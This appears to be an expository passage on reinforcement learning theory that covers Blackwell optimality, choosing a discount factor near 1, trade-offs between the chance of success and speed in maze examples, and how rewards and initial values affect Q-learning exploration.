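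The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. With two exits, the difference at the start is 2γ⁹ − γ³, which is zero in this range only at γ = 0 and about 0.891. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, and one of those policies is optimal at any given γ. The policies' values therefore cross for the last time at some γ below 1, and whichever policy is best just above that point stays best for every larger γ below 1.

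Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the number of states must be finite. Suppose a robot walks down an endless hallway and can leave by any door, where door n is n steps away and worth 1 − 1/n. It should leave by door 4 at γ = 0.9 and by door 32 at γ = 0.999. Each door is worse than the next once γ is close enough to 1, so no policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1. The proof also relies on the agent maximising an ordinary expected return. If it maximises a risk-adjusted return, the best discounted policy may depend on how many steps have passed. There are infinitely many such policies, and the theorem holds only in a modified form.

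### A ladder of criteria

In 1969 Arthur Veinott found a way to describe Blackwell optimality without mentioning γ. It uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which shrinks to 0 as γ rises to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher write out the expansion behind it. Multiplied by γ, which doesn't change any ranking, it is

γV = g/ρ + h + ρv₁ + ρ²v₂ + …

Here g is the average reward per step and h is the differential value from the last section, also called the **bias**. When ρ is tiny, any difference in g outweighs all later terms. If two policies have the same g, the comparison moves to h, then to v₁, and so on, just as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. Each of Veinott's criteria compares one more term than the one before it. A policy that is optimal under all of them is Blackwell optimal.

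The terms are easy to find in the maze with goal reward. For a robot that enters the exit on step T, γV is γ^T, which equals (1 + ρ)^(−T), or

1 − Tρ + ½T(T + 1)ρ² − …

When T depends on chance, each coefficient is an average.

| Policy | g | h | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long corridor | 0 | 1 | −10 | 55 |
| A corridor of exactly 7 steps | 0 | 1 | −7 | 28 |
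| Coin toss between short and long | 0 | 1 | −7 | 32.5 |
| Short corridor | 0 | 1 | −4 | 10 |

All of these policies have the same average reward. The bias, which in a task that ends is the undiscounted total reward, separates the policies that leave from the one that never does, but it doesn't separate those that leave from each other. The next term is minus the average number of steps, so it ranks the short corridor first. It leaves the coin toss and the seven-step corridor tied, and v₂ breaks that tie in favour of the coin toss. The preference for variable routes that appeared at γ = 0.9 remains when γ is near 1, but it matters only when policies tie on all the earlier terms.

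The number of criteria on the list that a designer needs depends on the rewards. With a reward of −1 per step, a route of T steps has a bias of −T, so the bias is enough to separate short routes from long ones. In the restarted maze, the average reward alone separates them.

### Success first, then speed

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, works out what this means for tasks with a pass-or-fail verdict. Every run ends within H steps and returns γ^(T−1) if it succeeds on step T, or 0 if it fails. When γ is close to 1, γ^(T−1) is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)(T − 1). Averaging over runs gives

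expected return = p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + a remainder

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of the successful runs. The remainder is never larger in size than ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the formula without the remainder gives 0.97 for the short corridor and 0.91 for the long one. The exact values are 0.9703 and 0.9135, and the bound on the error is 0.0036.

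As γ approaches 1, the term that depends on length shrinks to zero, while the effect of a difference in p does not. For γ close enough to 1, a policy with a higher p is therefore better. Between policies with the same p, the length term is the largest remaining difference, so the policy with the smaller L is better. Blackwell optimal policies therefore maximise the chance of success and then minimise the length of successful runs, the order that Teichteil-Königsbuch built directly into his rule. The length of failed runs has no effect, since a failure returns 0 whenever it comes. An agent that gives up at once on a hopeless run scores no better than one that uses up the whole time limit.

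Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that has only three policies. Two of them always succeed, in either 3 or 4 steps, and differ only in how often they take the longer route. The other finishes in 2 steps but sometimes fails. Suppose that policy A takes the longer route 20% of the time and policy B 80% of the time, and that the quick policy, C, succeeds 90% of the time. Their expected returns are then:

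| γ | A (3.2 steps on average) | B (3.8 steps on average) | C (2 steps, may fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.745 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

When γ is below about 0.915, the discount is strong enough to make C best. From there up to 1, A alone is best, and at exactly 1, A and B tie. Each policy's return changes smoothly with γ, but the set of best policies changes abruptly at γ = 1, so setting γ to 1 is not equivalent to setting it very close to 1. In these tasks, a Blackwell optimal policy is always among the best at γ = 1, because its return is at least as high as any other policy's for every γ just below 1 and the returns are continuous. But a policy can be among the best at γ = 1 without being Blackwell optimal. This is true of B and of the maze robot that needs 202 steps on average.

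The paper's existence proof assumes finitely many policies. A softmax allows infinitely many, and in the maze none of them is best, because the robot could always put slightly more probability on the short corridor. Ayoub and colleagues therefore also consider systems that train with a softmax but always pick the most probable action once deployed, which leaves finitely many policies.

Putting success strictly first has the same drawback as the undiscounted total. In the maze with the pit, the Blackwell optimal choice is still the corridor that takes 10,000 more steps to raise the chance of success from 0.998 to 0.999. A designer who thinks that absurd can penalize each step or use a moderate γ.

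### How close is close enough

The definition guarantees that some γ below 1 is high enough but does not specify its value. In the pit example, the discounted robot switches to the safer corridor only when 1 − γ is below about 10⁻⁷. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ), here about ten million steps, the horizon, and it is a convenient measure of how far ahead a discounted agent looks.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the **Blackwell discount factor** as the lowest value above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. It is about 0.891 for the maze with two exits and 0.915 for the three policies above. They stress that this can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent picks one of three actions at the start, worth

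- 1
- 6γ − 8γ²
- (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The constant 1 is the best of these up to γ = 1/4, and again from 1/2 onwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the last action is also worth 1, so a program solving the problem there may return it, although it is worse for every higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, but definitions vary. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines its threshold as the point from which a Blackwell optimal strategy stays optimal, which would be 1/2 here.

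The same example shows that raising γ until the best policy stops changing is not a reliable way to choose a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch between two candidates any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. A policy that is best from 0.9 to 0.99 may therefore not be best at 0.999.

A designer can instead use a guaranteed upper bound. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one that assumes nothing about the structure of the MDP, only that its rewards and probabilities are fractions. The bound can be far larger than necessary. For the sixteen-state two-exit maze, it guarantees that a horizon of about 10³⁸¹ steps is long enough, when the true figure is about 9.

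Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, bring this down a long way. Their bound depends on three numbers: n, the number of states; W, the size of the largest reward, with all rewards written as whole numbers; and M, the common denominator of the transition probabilities. If every probability is a multiple of 1/100, for instance, M is 100. The horizon at the threshold is at most

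1 + 4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × B

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects (rounding down), which grows roughly like 2ⁿ. In the two-exit maze W is 2, M is 1 and B is 24,310, so a horizon of 194,481 steps is enough and γ = 0.999995 is safe.

Earlier proofs compared every policy with every other. Allamigeon and colleagues show that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough. The crossing points are then roots of polynomials with about half the degree and much smaller coefficients. A classical bound by Cauchy limits how close to ρ = 0 these roots can be. The result also covers games in which two players with opposite aims take turns.

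### Why the horizon can be so long

Allamigeon and colleagues show that the exponential growth in n is real by constructing an MDP that needs a horizon of more than (2W − 1) × Mⁿ⁻¹ steps. The agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0 or lose 2W − 1 on an attempt to secure a reward of 1 per step for ever. An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 events in a row occur, each with probability 1/M. Success takes Mⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, for an expected total loss of (2W − 1) × Mⁿ⁻¹, so trying is worthwhile only if the agent counts rewards at least that many steps ahead. With fair coins, 21 states and a loss of 1 per attempt, the agent needs twenty heads in a row and a horizon of more than a million steps. Each additional state doubles that horizon.

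For that MDP, the upper bound is about 3 trillion steps. Both results include the factor Mⁿ⁻¹, but they differ by a factor that grows like B. Closing this gap is an open problem.

The gap is different in deterministic problems. For rewards of a fixed size, the logarithm of the horizon grows no faster than √n × log n, and in the worst known examples it grows like the cube root of n × log n. In the worst case, the horizon itself therefore grows faster than any polynomial in n but slower than exponentially. Allamigeon and colleagues have shown that their polynomials are about as small as they can be, so a better bound would need new facts about where the roots lie, or a method that doesn't compare policies through polynomials.

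Designers can settle for a weaker guarantee than Blackwell optimality, namely that the discounted policy is best as far as v₁. In an environment without chance, this requires a horizon that grows only as the fifth power of n. In the maze with two exits, the required horizon is 49,505 steps, and v₁ is the term that separates short routes from long ones when their rewards are equal. In general, the comparison may have to continue to vₙ₋₂ before Blackwell optimality is certain, but without chance a number of terms proportional to √n is enough, again for rewards of a fixed size.

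### Using a discount factor near 1

These bounds help a designer who knows n, W and M, but a robot learning from experience usually doesn't know them. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the threshold is hard to find even when the transitions and rewards are known. In their experiments, the threshold also differed between environments of the same family.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can either stay where it is for a tiny reward ε on every step or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 on every step. The discounted agent stays whenever ε is larger than γᴴ, even though almost anyone would tell it to walk. With ε = 0.01, walking becomes optimal above γ = 0.9954 if H is 1,000, and above 0.9999954 if H is a million. No single γ is high enough for every H. Ayoub and colleagues observe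 that for any finite collection of tasks, the highest of their thresholds works for all of them, although a new task may have a higher one.

Knowing the threshold isn't enough either, because Denis also proves that an agent with nearly exact values can still choose badly. With H = 1,000 and γ = 0.996, safely above the threshold, the action values for walking and for staying one more step differ by only 0.008, although values can reach 250. An error of 0.005 in each could make the agent stay forever, averaging 0.01 per step instead of 1.

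A higher γ widens the difference in that example but narrows it in the original maze. There, the short corridor and the alcove differ in value by γ³ − γ⁵, which is close to 2(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.999999 the tie is broken by a difference of only 0.000002. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a γ of 1 − 10⁻⁹ is rounded to exactly 1 and all the ties return. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ above the threshold but below a ceiling that depends on the precision of the computation. That range may be narrow. For the corridor with the pit, only one 32-bit number lies between the threshold and 1.

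These objections have good replies when the MDP is fully known. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can solve a discounted MDP in time that depends on the number of digits in γ, not on the horizon. A γ with 381 nines after the decimal point has only 381 digits, so their bound gives a polynomial-time algorithm, provided the arithmetic keeps enough digits. Another option is to compare the terms of Veinott's expansion in order, which avoids choosing γ. Methods for this exist, including one that solves about three linear programs per state, but in 2023 Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation.

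Neither reply helps an agent that has to estimate everything from samples. For a pass-or-fail task, the agent's designer could drop the discount, measure success rate and length separately, and use length only to choose between policies with equal success rates. But telling a success rate of 0.998 from one of 0.999 takes on the order of ten thousand runs of each corridor, and no number of runs can establish that two rates are exactly equal. The designer has to decide how small a difference to ignore, which again determines how much success the robot may give up for speed.

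## Where the formulations disagree: fast routes that may fail

The formulations differ most in how much probability of success a robot should give up for speed. Suppose the short corridor now has a pit in front of the exit. On step 4 the robot either enters the exit, with probability 0.9, or falls into the pit and stays there forever. The long corridor still always leads to the exit on step 10. Under a step cost, a robot in the pit continues to receive a reward of −1 per step.

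| Formulation | Shortcut | Long corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, γ = 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Long corridor |
| Step cost, γ = 1 | −∞ | −10 | Long corridor |
| Average reward, maze restarted after each escape | 0 | 0.1 | Long corridor |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.873 | 0.914 | Long corridor |
| Step cost, γ = 0.99 | −13.55 | −9.56 | Long corridor |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.95 | 0.772 | 0.630 | Shortcut |
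| Step cost, γ = 0.95 | −5.34 | −8.03 | Shortcut |

Without discounting, the robot should take the long corridor under either reward scheme. With the goal reward, the expected return is 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the shortcut. With the step penalty, the shortcut's expected return is negative infinity, because the robot has a 10% chance of being penalised forever. In the restarted maze, a robot that always takes the shortcut falls into the pit on its tenth run on average and earns nothing afterwards.

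With discounting, the shortcut is worth 0.9γ³ and the long corridor γ⁹, so the shortcut is better when γ⁶ is below 0.9, which means γ below about 0.983. This threshold is the maze's Blackwell discount factor. With the step cost, the optimal route changes at the same threshold, because the two reward schemes rank all policies identically under discounting.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot would take the shortcut even if the pit caught 26 robots in 100. A factor of 0.99 is also too low if the safe route is long enough. If that route takes 1,000 more steps than the shortcut, the robot would take the shortcut whenever its chance of success was above about 1 in 23,000. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for every γ below 1, there is some problem in which discounting favours the policy less likely to reach the goal.

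If γ = 0.95 describes a real 5% risk of breaking down after each step, the robot should take the shortcut. The long corridor has more steps on which the robot could break down, so its chance of getting out that way is 0.630, compared with 0.772 by the shortcut. If the designer chose 0.95 to make learning easier, the shortcut exposes the robot to a 10% risk of the pit without reducing any real risk of breakdown.

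### Discounting as a taste for risk

The disagreement arises because γ^(T−1) is a convex function of the arrival step T. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it. This is why the discounted robot preferred a coin toss between the original corridors to a sure 7 steps. The preference grows as the possible times move further apart. Suppose one corridor takes 1 or 19 steps with equal probability, and another always takes 10. At γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth (1 + 0.150)/2 = 0.575 and the sure route 0.387. The robot would choose the gamble over any sure route of 7 steps or more. Under an undiscounted step cost, both corridors are worth −10.

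Under discounting, never arriving is the limit of arriving later and later. At γ = 0.9, arriving on step 10 instead of step 4 loses 0.342, and never arriving loses only another 0.387. Under an undiscounted step cost, the corresponding losses are 6 and infinity. The infinite loss rules out any route that risks the pit, but a risky route can still be optimal if failure only delays arrival. If the pit had a ladder to the exit that took L steps to climb, the shortcut would take 4 + 0.1L steps on average and would be optimal whenever L was below 60.

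Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, expresses the same point in terms of utility theory. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and assigns utility β^r to a total undiscounted reward of r, for some β above 1. This utility function is exponential and convex, so the agent seeks risk. A run of T steps has a total reward of −T and a utility of β^(−T). If β is 1/γ, that utility is γ^T, which is γ times the run's discounted goal reward. Both are 0 for a run that never ends. Maximising discounted goal reward is therefore equivalent to maximising this risk-seeking utility with a reward of −1 per step.

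Koenig thinks this interpretation fits more robots than the usual ones, because robots can seldom invest their rewards at interest and often face no serious risk of dying after each action. It also gives designers an argument for discounting if they prefer a chance of arriving very early to a reliable average. They should then choose γ to match that preference.

His example of a robot stacking blocks has no traps. The robot must build a stack of a black, a white and a black block. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block onto another takes one minute, but nine times out of ten the block falls onto the table. Painting two blocks already in a stack completes the task in exactly six minutes, while a plan that relies on moving blocks takes 21 minutes on average but can finish in three. The painting plan is best if the discount factor per minute is above about 0.39.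 Below that, plans that include the unreliable move do better, and below about 0.01 the 21-minute plan is best.

Those discount factors look very low because each applies to a whole minute. The equivalent factors for a robot that discounts every second are about 0.984 and 0.926, which would not look unusual in a reinforcement learning program.

### Removing the traps

*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) applies this analysis to traps such as steep slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones, where reaching the goal often matters more than travel time. The paper uses the risk-seeking behaviour that discounting produces to explain exactly when a discounted robot gives up certain arrival at the goal. An undiscounted step cost guarantees arrival. Undiscounted goal reward does too, but it creates no preference for speed.

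Koenig's thesis gives a small example of the failure. One plan has a 50% chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it at a cost of 3. With β = 2, which corresponds to γ = 0.5, the risky plan has an expected utility of 0.25 and the safe plan has 0.125.

The remedy, which Koenig and Liu call selective state deletion, is to remove every state from which no plan is certain to reach the goal, along with every action that might lead to such a state. In the maze, this removes the pit and then the shortcut, so the robot takes the long corridor at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The deletion keeps every plan that was certain to reach the goal.

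The method works because discounting can make a robot risk a trap, but never makes it stay in a state from which it could still reach the goal. Suppose an optimal plan could bring the robot to a state from which that plan never reaches the goal, though another plan would. The plan earns 0 from there. Changing its action in such a state to give the robot some chance of arriving would raise its value, so the plan was not optimal. Therefore, once the goal is reachable with certainty from every remaining state, an optimal discounted plan is certain to reach it.

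A planner can find the states to delete by first solving the problem with undiscounted goal reward, which gives each state's highest chance of success. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses this calculation to identify **dead ends**, the states where that chance is 0. State deletion also removes states where the chance is between 0 and 1.

The method requires a map, so it cannot protect a robot that is still discovering where the pits are. It also doesn't remove the preference for risk, so a robot with γ = 0.9 would still choose a gamble between 1 and 19 steps over a route that always takes 10. Finally, it treats all shortcuts that can fail the same way, removing those that fail once in a billion runs along with those that fail once in ten.

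### When no route is certain to arrive

If the long corridor also has a pit, state deletion removes the start state, and the undiscounted step cost is infinite for every policy. The remaining options are the two approaches from Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, which are to give failure a finite penalty or to rank policies by success first and cost second.

Ranking by success first, often called the dual criterion, takes two steps. The planner finds the highest chance of success from each state, P*, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. Among the remaining policies, it then finds the one with the lowest expected total penalty, counting only successful runs. For this second step, Kolobov and colleagues multiply the probability of each move from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s). For example, if a robot is equally likely to land in a cell with a 0.9 chance of success or one with a 0.3 chance, its overall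 chance of success is 0.6. The adjusted probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which are the chances of landing in each cell given that the robot eventually succeeds. The adjusted problem has no dead ends, so ordinary shortest-path methods can solve it.

Policies are easier to compute when failure has a finite penalty. On their test problems, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were optimal under both approaches, and did so at least ten times as fast. But they knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, and one that is too low can hide large differences in risk. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4 for failure, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner might return either.

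A high discount factor cannot replace the dual criterion when failure ends the penalties. In the example from Teichteil-Königsbuch where the robot gets a reward of 1 at the outset for choosing an action that succeeds only 5% of the time, the dead end carries no penalty. The risky action's discounted total is better than the safe one's by 2 at every γ, however close to 1.

Counting only successful runs also ignores how many steps the robot takes before it fails. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that still puts success first but counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal is out of reach. Suppose two corridors each succeed 90% of the time. One takes 100 steps and has its pit on the first step, while the other takes 95 and has its pit on the last. The dual criterion favours the 95-step corridor. The variant favours the 100-step corridor,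 because early failures lower its average cost to 90.1 steps, compared with 95 for the other.

Both rules share the drawback of undiscounted goal reward, which Freire and Delgado illustrate with a person who can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. The dual criterion selects the bridge however far upstream the person could start swimming, and however small the remaining risk. Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), assigns each run a utility of

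u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not

where C is the run's total cost, u is a bounded function that falls as C rises, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the range of u, every successful run is better than every failed one, however expensive the success. That ranking applies to single runs. Policies are ranked by expected utility, so a cheap policy can still beat one that is slightly more likely to succeed.

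If one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at an average cost of 1,000 and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1, the dual criterion selects the first. GUBS can rank the second higher, but if u ranges over 1 unit and K is above 89, the first ranks higher whatever the costs are. In general, with that range, a policy can outrank a more reliable one only if its probability of success is more than K/(1 + K) times the other's. This limit holds in every problem, and no fixed discount factor or failure penalty provides one that does.

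*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) studies the case where u is exponential. In the maze, a successful run is then worth γ^T + K and a run that ends in the pit is worth 0, so the criterion is a weighted sum of discounted and undiscounted goal reward. At γ = 0.9 and K = 2, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × (0.656 + 2) = 2.390 and the long corridor is worth 0.349 + 2 = 2.349, so the robot should take the shortcut. After one lap of the alcove, the values fall to 2.278 and 2.282, so it should take the long corridor.

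The robot becomes more cautious because the steps already taken shrink the discounted part of the sum but not the bonus. It therefore has to remember its accumulated cost, which makes the policy larger to store, but it avoids the reversals that came from combining two discount rates without tracking time. Freire and colleagues prove that beyond a certain accumulated cost, the best policy stops changing and prioritizes the chance of success.

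In Freire and Delgado's river simulations, GUBS found no better compromises than the other two methods. When the current carried the swimmer downstream on 40% or 60% of moves, varying K, γ or the failure penalty gave similar combinations of success and cost. At 80%, their main version of GUBS did worse than the other two, though a flatter u narrowed the gap. The advantage of GUBS is that a designer can set its parameters without knowing the particular river.

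### Setting a price on success

The choice between these rules depends on whether the designer would give up any chance of success to save time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for an agent that would never make this trade, in problems with a single kind of unsafe outcome. Representing the agent's preferences requires two numbers. The agent first minimizes the probability of the unsafe outcome, then breaks ties by maximizing a total in which each reward is weighted by the probability that the run stays safe.

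The continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out such preferences. Under this axiom, if a quick escape is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than the pit, then some small enough risk of the pit must be worth taking for the quick escape. Designers can test whether they agree by asking if they would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of failure to save a day. Most designers of delivery robots presumably would, so putting success strictly first does not describe what they want.

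They then need to decide how many extra steps a higher chance of success is worth. Suppose a designer would accept up to 6 extra steps to raise the chance from 0.9 to 1. A failure penalty of 60 steps fits that answer, and so does γ = 0.983. The two rules also agree closely about smaller risks, but they differ about large ones. To raise the chance from 0.1 to 1, the penalty justifies up to 54 extra steps and the discount up to 131. If the only route took 61 steps, a robot with the penalty would do better to give up at once, while the discounted robot would still go, since discounting makes any arrival worth more than none. To choose between the rules, the designer should therefore also consider routes that are very risky or very long. A designer who would refuse a shortcut below some level of reliability, however long the alternative, needs a rule that limits how much reliability can be traded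 for speed, such as GUBS.

Stating the required chance of success directly may be easier. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel object that the dual criterion gives an operator no control over the compromise and that a failure penalty gives only indirect control. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, they let the operator set a minimum probability of reaching the goal, then look for a low-cost policy that meets it. On aircraft routing and a blocks problem, the resulting policies cost much less than policies that put success strictly first.

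Such a rule can favour giving up if failure carries no penalty. If the required chance of success is 0.9, a robot with only the safe 10-step corridor can lower its average number of steps from 10 to 9 by abandoning one run in ten at the start. Roche and colleagues attribute this bias towards failure to methods that let the planner give up without penalty, and report that their own method avoids it.

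## How values change from state to state, and what a learner can detect

The routes compared so far are best for a robot that knows the exact values. A robot that learns by trial and error has only estimates, and it needs them to be accurate enough to separate a good action from a slightly worse one. How accurate depends partly on the **value gradient**, which is how much the value changes from one state to its neighbour. (It has nothing to do with the policy gradient.)

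Take a long corridor with the exit at one end, in which every move succeeds and the robot can walk either way. The value d steps from the exit exceeds the value one step further back by

- 1 − 1 = 0 under goal reward with γ = 1
- γ^(d−1) − γ^d = γ^(d−1)(1 − γ) under goal reward with γ below 1
- −d + (d + 1) = 1 under step cost with γ = 1

With an undiscounted goal reward, every cell in the corridor has the same value, because the robot is sure to reach the exit from any of them. With a step cost, value rises by the same amount with each step towards the exit. With a discounted goal reward, the difference in value between neighbouring cells shrinks by a factor of γ for each step away from the exit.

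Raising γ has two opposite effects on that slope. It increases the value of distant cells, which makes the slope steeper, but it also brings the values of neighbouring cells closer together, which makes it shallower. The slope at distance d is greatest at γ = 1 − 1/d, where its derivative with respect to γ, (d − 1)γ^(d−2) − dγ^(d−1), is zero.

| Steps to the exit | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 | Steepest at |
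|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0656 | 0.0407 | 0.0096 | 0 | γ = 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.0135 | 0.0189 | 0.0083 | 0 | γ = 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 | 0.0037 | 0 | γ = 0.99 |

Therefore, no single discount factor gives the steepest value slope along the whole corridor. At distance d, the steepest slope is only about 0.37/d, so distant cells are hard to tell apart whatever γ is.

### Action gaps and estimation error

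The robot chooses between actions, so its mistakes depend on the **action gap**, the difference in action value between the best action and the next best. At distance d, walking towards the exit is worth γ^(d−1) and walking away is worth γ^(d+1), because the robot then has to walk back. The gap is γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²), which is nearly twice the value gradient when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to ε. At worst, the robot underrates the best action by ε and overrates the other by ε, so it can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε. If ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.02. When the exit is 20 steps away, the gap is 0.026 at γ = 0.9, 0.037 at γ = 0.95 and 0.016 at γ = 0.99, so only the robot with γ = 0.99 might turn the wrong way. At 40 steps, no discount factor gives a gap above 0.0184, so any of these robots might turn the wrong way. *A Convergence Framework for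 Deep V-Learning* (2026) applies the same 2ε rule to neural networks whose estimates drift while the agent acts.

Under an undiscounted step cost, the gap is 2 at every distance. Comparing the gaps directly overstates the step cost's advantage, because its values are larger and a learner's errors may be larger too. In a corridor of 40 steps, the step-cost robot can tolerate errors of just under 1 in values of up to 40, or about 2.5%. The discounted robot at its best γ can tolerate errors of about 0.9% of its largest value. Relative to the size of the values, the step cost is better by a factor of about 2.7, instead of the factor of 100 between the gaps.

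If the errors come from random noise, the robot can reduce them by averaging over more runs, but a gap one tenth the size takes about 100 times as many runs to detect. A learner with a limited number of runs may therefore fail to find an optimal policy, even though its estimates would become correct with enough runs.

Small gaps between action values are also hard to learn when the actions share a large common value. Reward centering removes an offset shared by all states, but the actions within one state also share much of their value. At γ = 0.99, the three openings at the start of the maze are worth 0.970, 0.951 and 0.914, and an ordinary learner has to learn the common 0.9 separately for each. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a final layer to the neural network. The network produces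 small numbers, and the layer adds a multiple of their average to each of them. With a multiple of 2, for example, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, but one adjustment now changes both estimates.

The layer improved the overall scores of two standard algorithms on 57 Atari games. For one of these algorithms, deep Q-networks, it also widened the action gaps and reduced overestimation of values. Because both changed at once, the scores don't show how much the wider gaps contributed to the improvement.

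### Reaching the exit for the first time

The robot must find a reward before any gap can guide it. Researchers had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to do this unless it was given an extra exploration mechanism. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that changing the rewards or the initial values is enough to avoid this.

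They studied Q-learning in environments without chance. The robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with

reward + γ × the highest estimate in the state where it lands

Under goal reward, if all estimates start at zero, every update before the first escape replaces an estimate with 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The estimates therefore stay at zero whatever the robot tries. It wanders at random if it breaks ties at random, and may circle forever if it breaks them by a fixed rule.

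Random wandering is harmless in the small maze, where it reaches the exit in 8 steps on average. It is much slower in a maze with an entrance hall followed by a line of twenty rooms. The hall has one door, to the first room. Each room has one door onwards, which in the last room leads to the exit, and one door back to the hall. A robot that picks doors at random must choose the onward door twenty times in a row to get out, which takes about 3.1 million steps on average. Each additional room doubles that number.

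With an undiscounted step cost, the same robot needs at most 671 steps. To derive this limit, we track the sum of all its estimates minus the highest estimate in its current room. A step from room s to room s′ replaces U(s), the highest estimate in s, with −1 + U(s′), so the sum changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s). The subtracted estimate changes by U(s′) − U(s), so the difference falls by exactly 1 on every step. No estimate can fall below the correct action value, and the correct values in this building add up to −671, so the robot must reach the exit within 671 steps.

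Koenig and Simmons prove that in deterministic environments where every state is reachable from every other, the number of steps grows at most as the cube of the number of states. Their paper *Exploration with and without a Map* describes a case where it can grow that fast. Each state has actions leading back to all the earlier ones, and an unlucky robot tries all of these before the action that leads on. With 20 states this can take at least 1,330 steps. Drawing a map would not help in that case, because a map is useful only for actions the robot has already tried. So no other method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst case, although methods that draw a map are faster in some environments.

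### Starting values

Goal reward can produce the same exploration if the estimates start at 1 and γ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, the estimate for the robot's first move drops from 1 to 0.9, which makes that move less attractive than any move it has not tried. Koenig proves that the cubic bound then holds for goal reward too.

The conversion between discounted goal reward and discounted step cost explains this, because it holds throughout Q-learning, not only for the final values. It turns a goal-reward estimate of 1/γ into a step-cost estimate of 0. A robot that learns from discounted step costs with initial estimates of 0 therefore behaves exactly like one that learns from discounted goal reward with initial estimates of 1/γ, if both break ties the same way. The step cost speeds up the search because 0 is an optimistic estimate when every step is penalised.

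Optimistic initial estimates don't help the robot explore when its only reward is an undiscounted one for escaping. If the estimates all start at the same value, they don't change until the robot escapes, so it wanders at random until then. It needs a step cost or some other means of exploring.

In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat give a general threshold for initial values when γ is below 1. If each ordinary step has reward r, the threshold is r/(1 − γ), the value of wandering forever. A learner that starts above this value prefers untried actions, one that starts at it acts randomly, and one that starts below it keeps returning to places it already knows. They tested the first two cases on a simulated mouse in a 20 × 20 maze, where moves often did not go as intended. The mouse that started above the threshold found the cheese sooner in its first trials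 than the one that started at it, but later took longer because it was still exploring. They left out the third case because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese.

The polynomial bounds cover only the time until the first arrival at the goal, and only deterministic environments. Koenig points out that where outcomes depend on chance, bad luck can make the estimate of a good action's value too low. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try the good action again, and so never correct the error.

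Learning can also create a preference for a route that is no better under the objective. This can happen in the original maze with undiscounted goal reward, if the robot's estimates start at zero and it breaks ties at random. Its first run through the short corridor raises the estimate for the last move to 1, the second raises the estimate for the move before that, and the fourth raises the estimate for the corridor's opening at the junction. From then on the robot always takes the short corridor. The long corridor needs ten runs to reach the same point, so the robot settles on the short one about 95% of the time. But if it keeps trying the other openings occasionally, their estimates also rise to 1 and the preference disappears.

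### Rewards on a 60-state chain

Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, but a learner can find that policy faster with some than with others. In 2022, Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning's speed varied widely across those 5,000.

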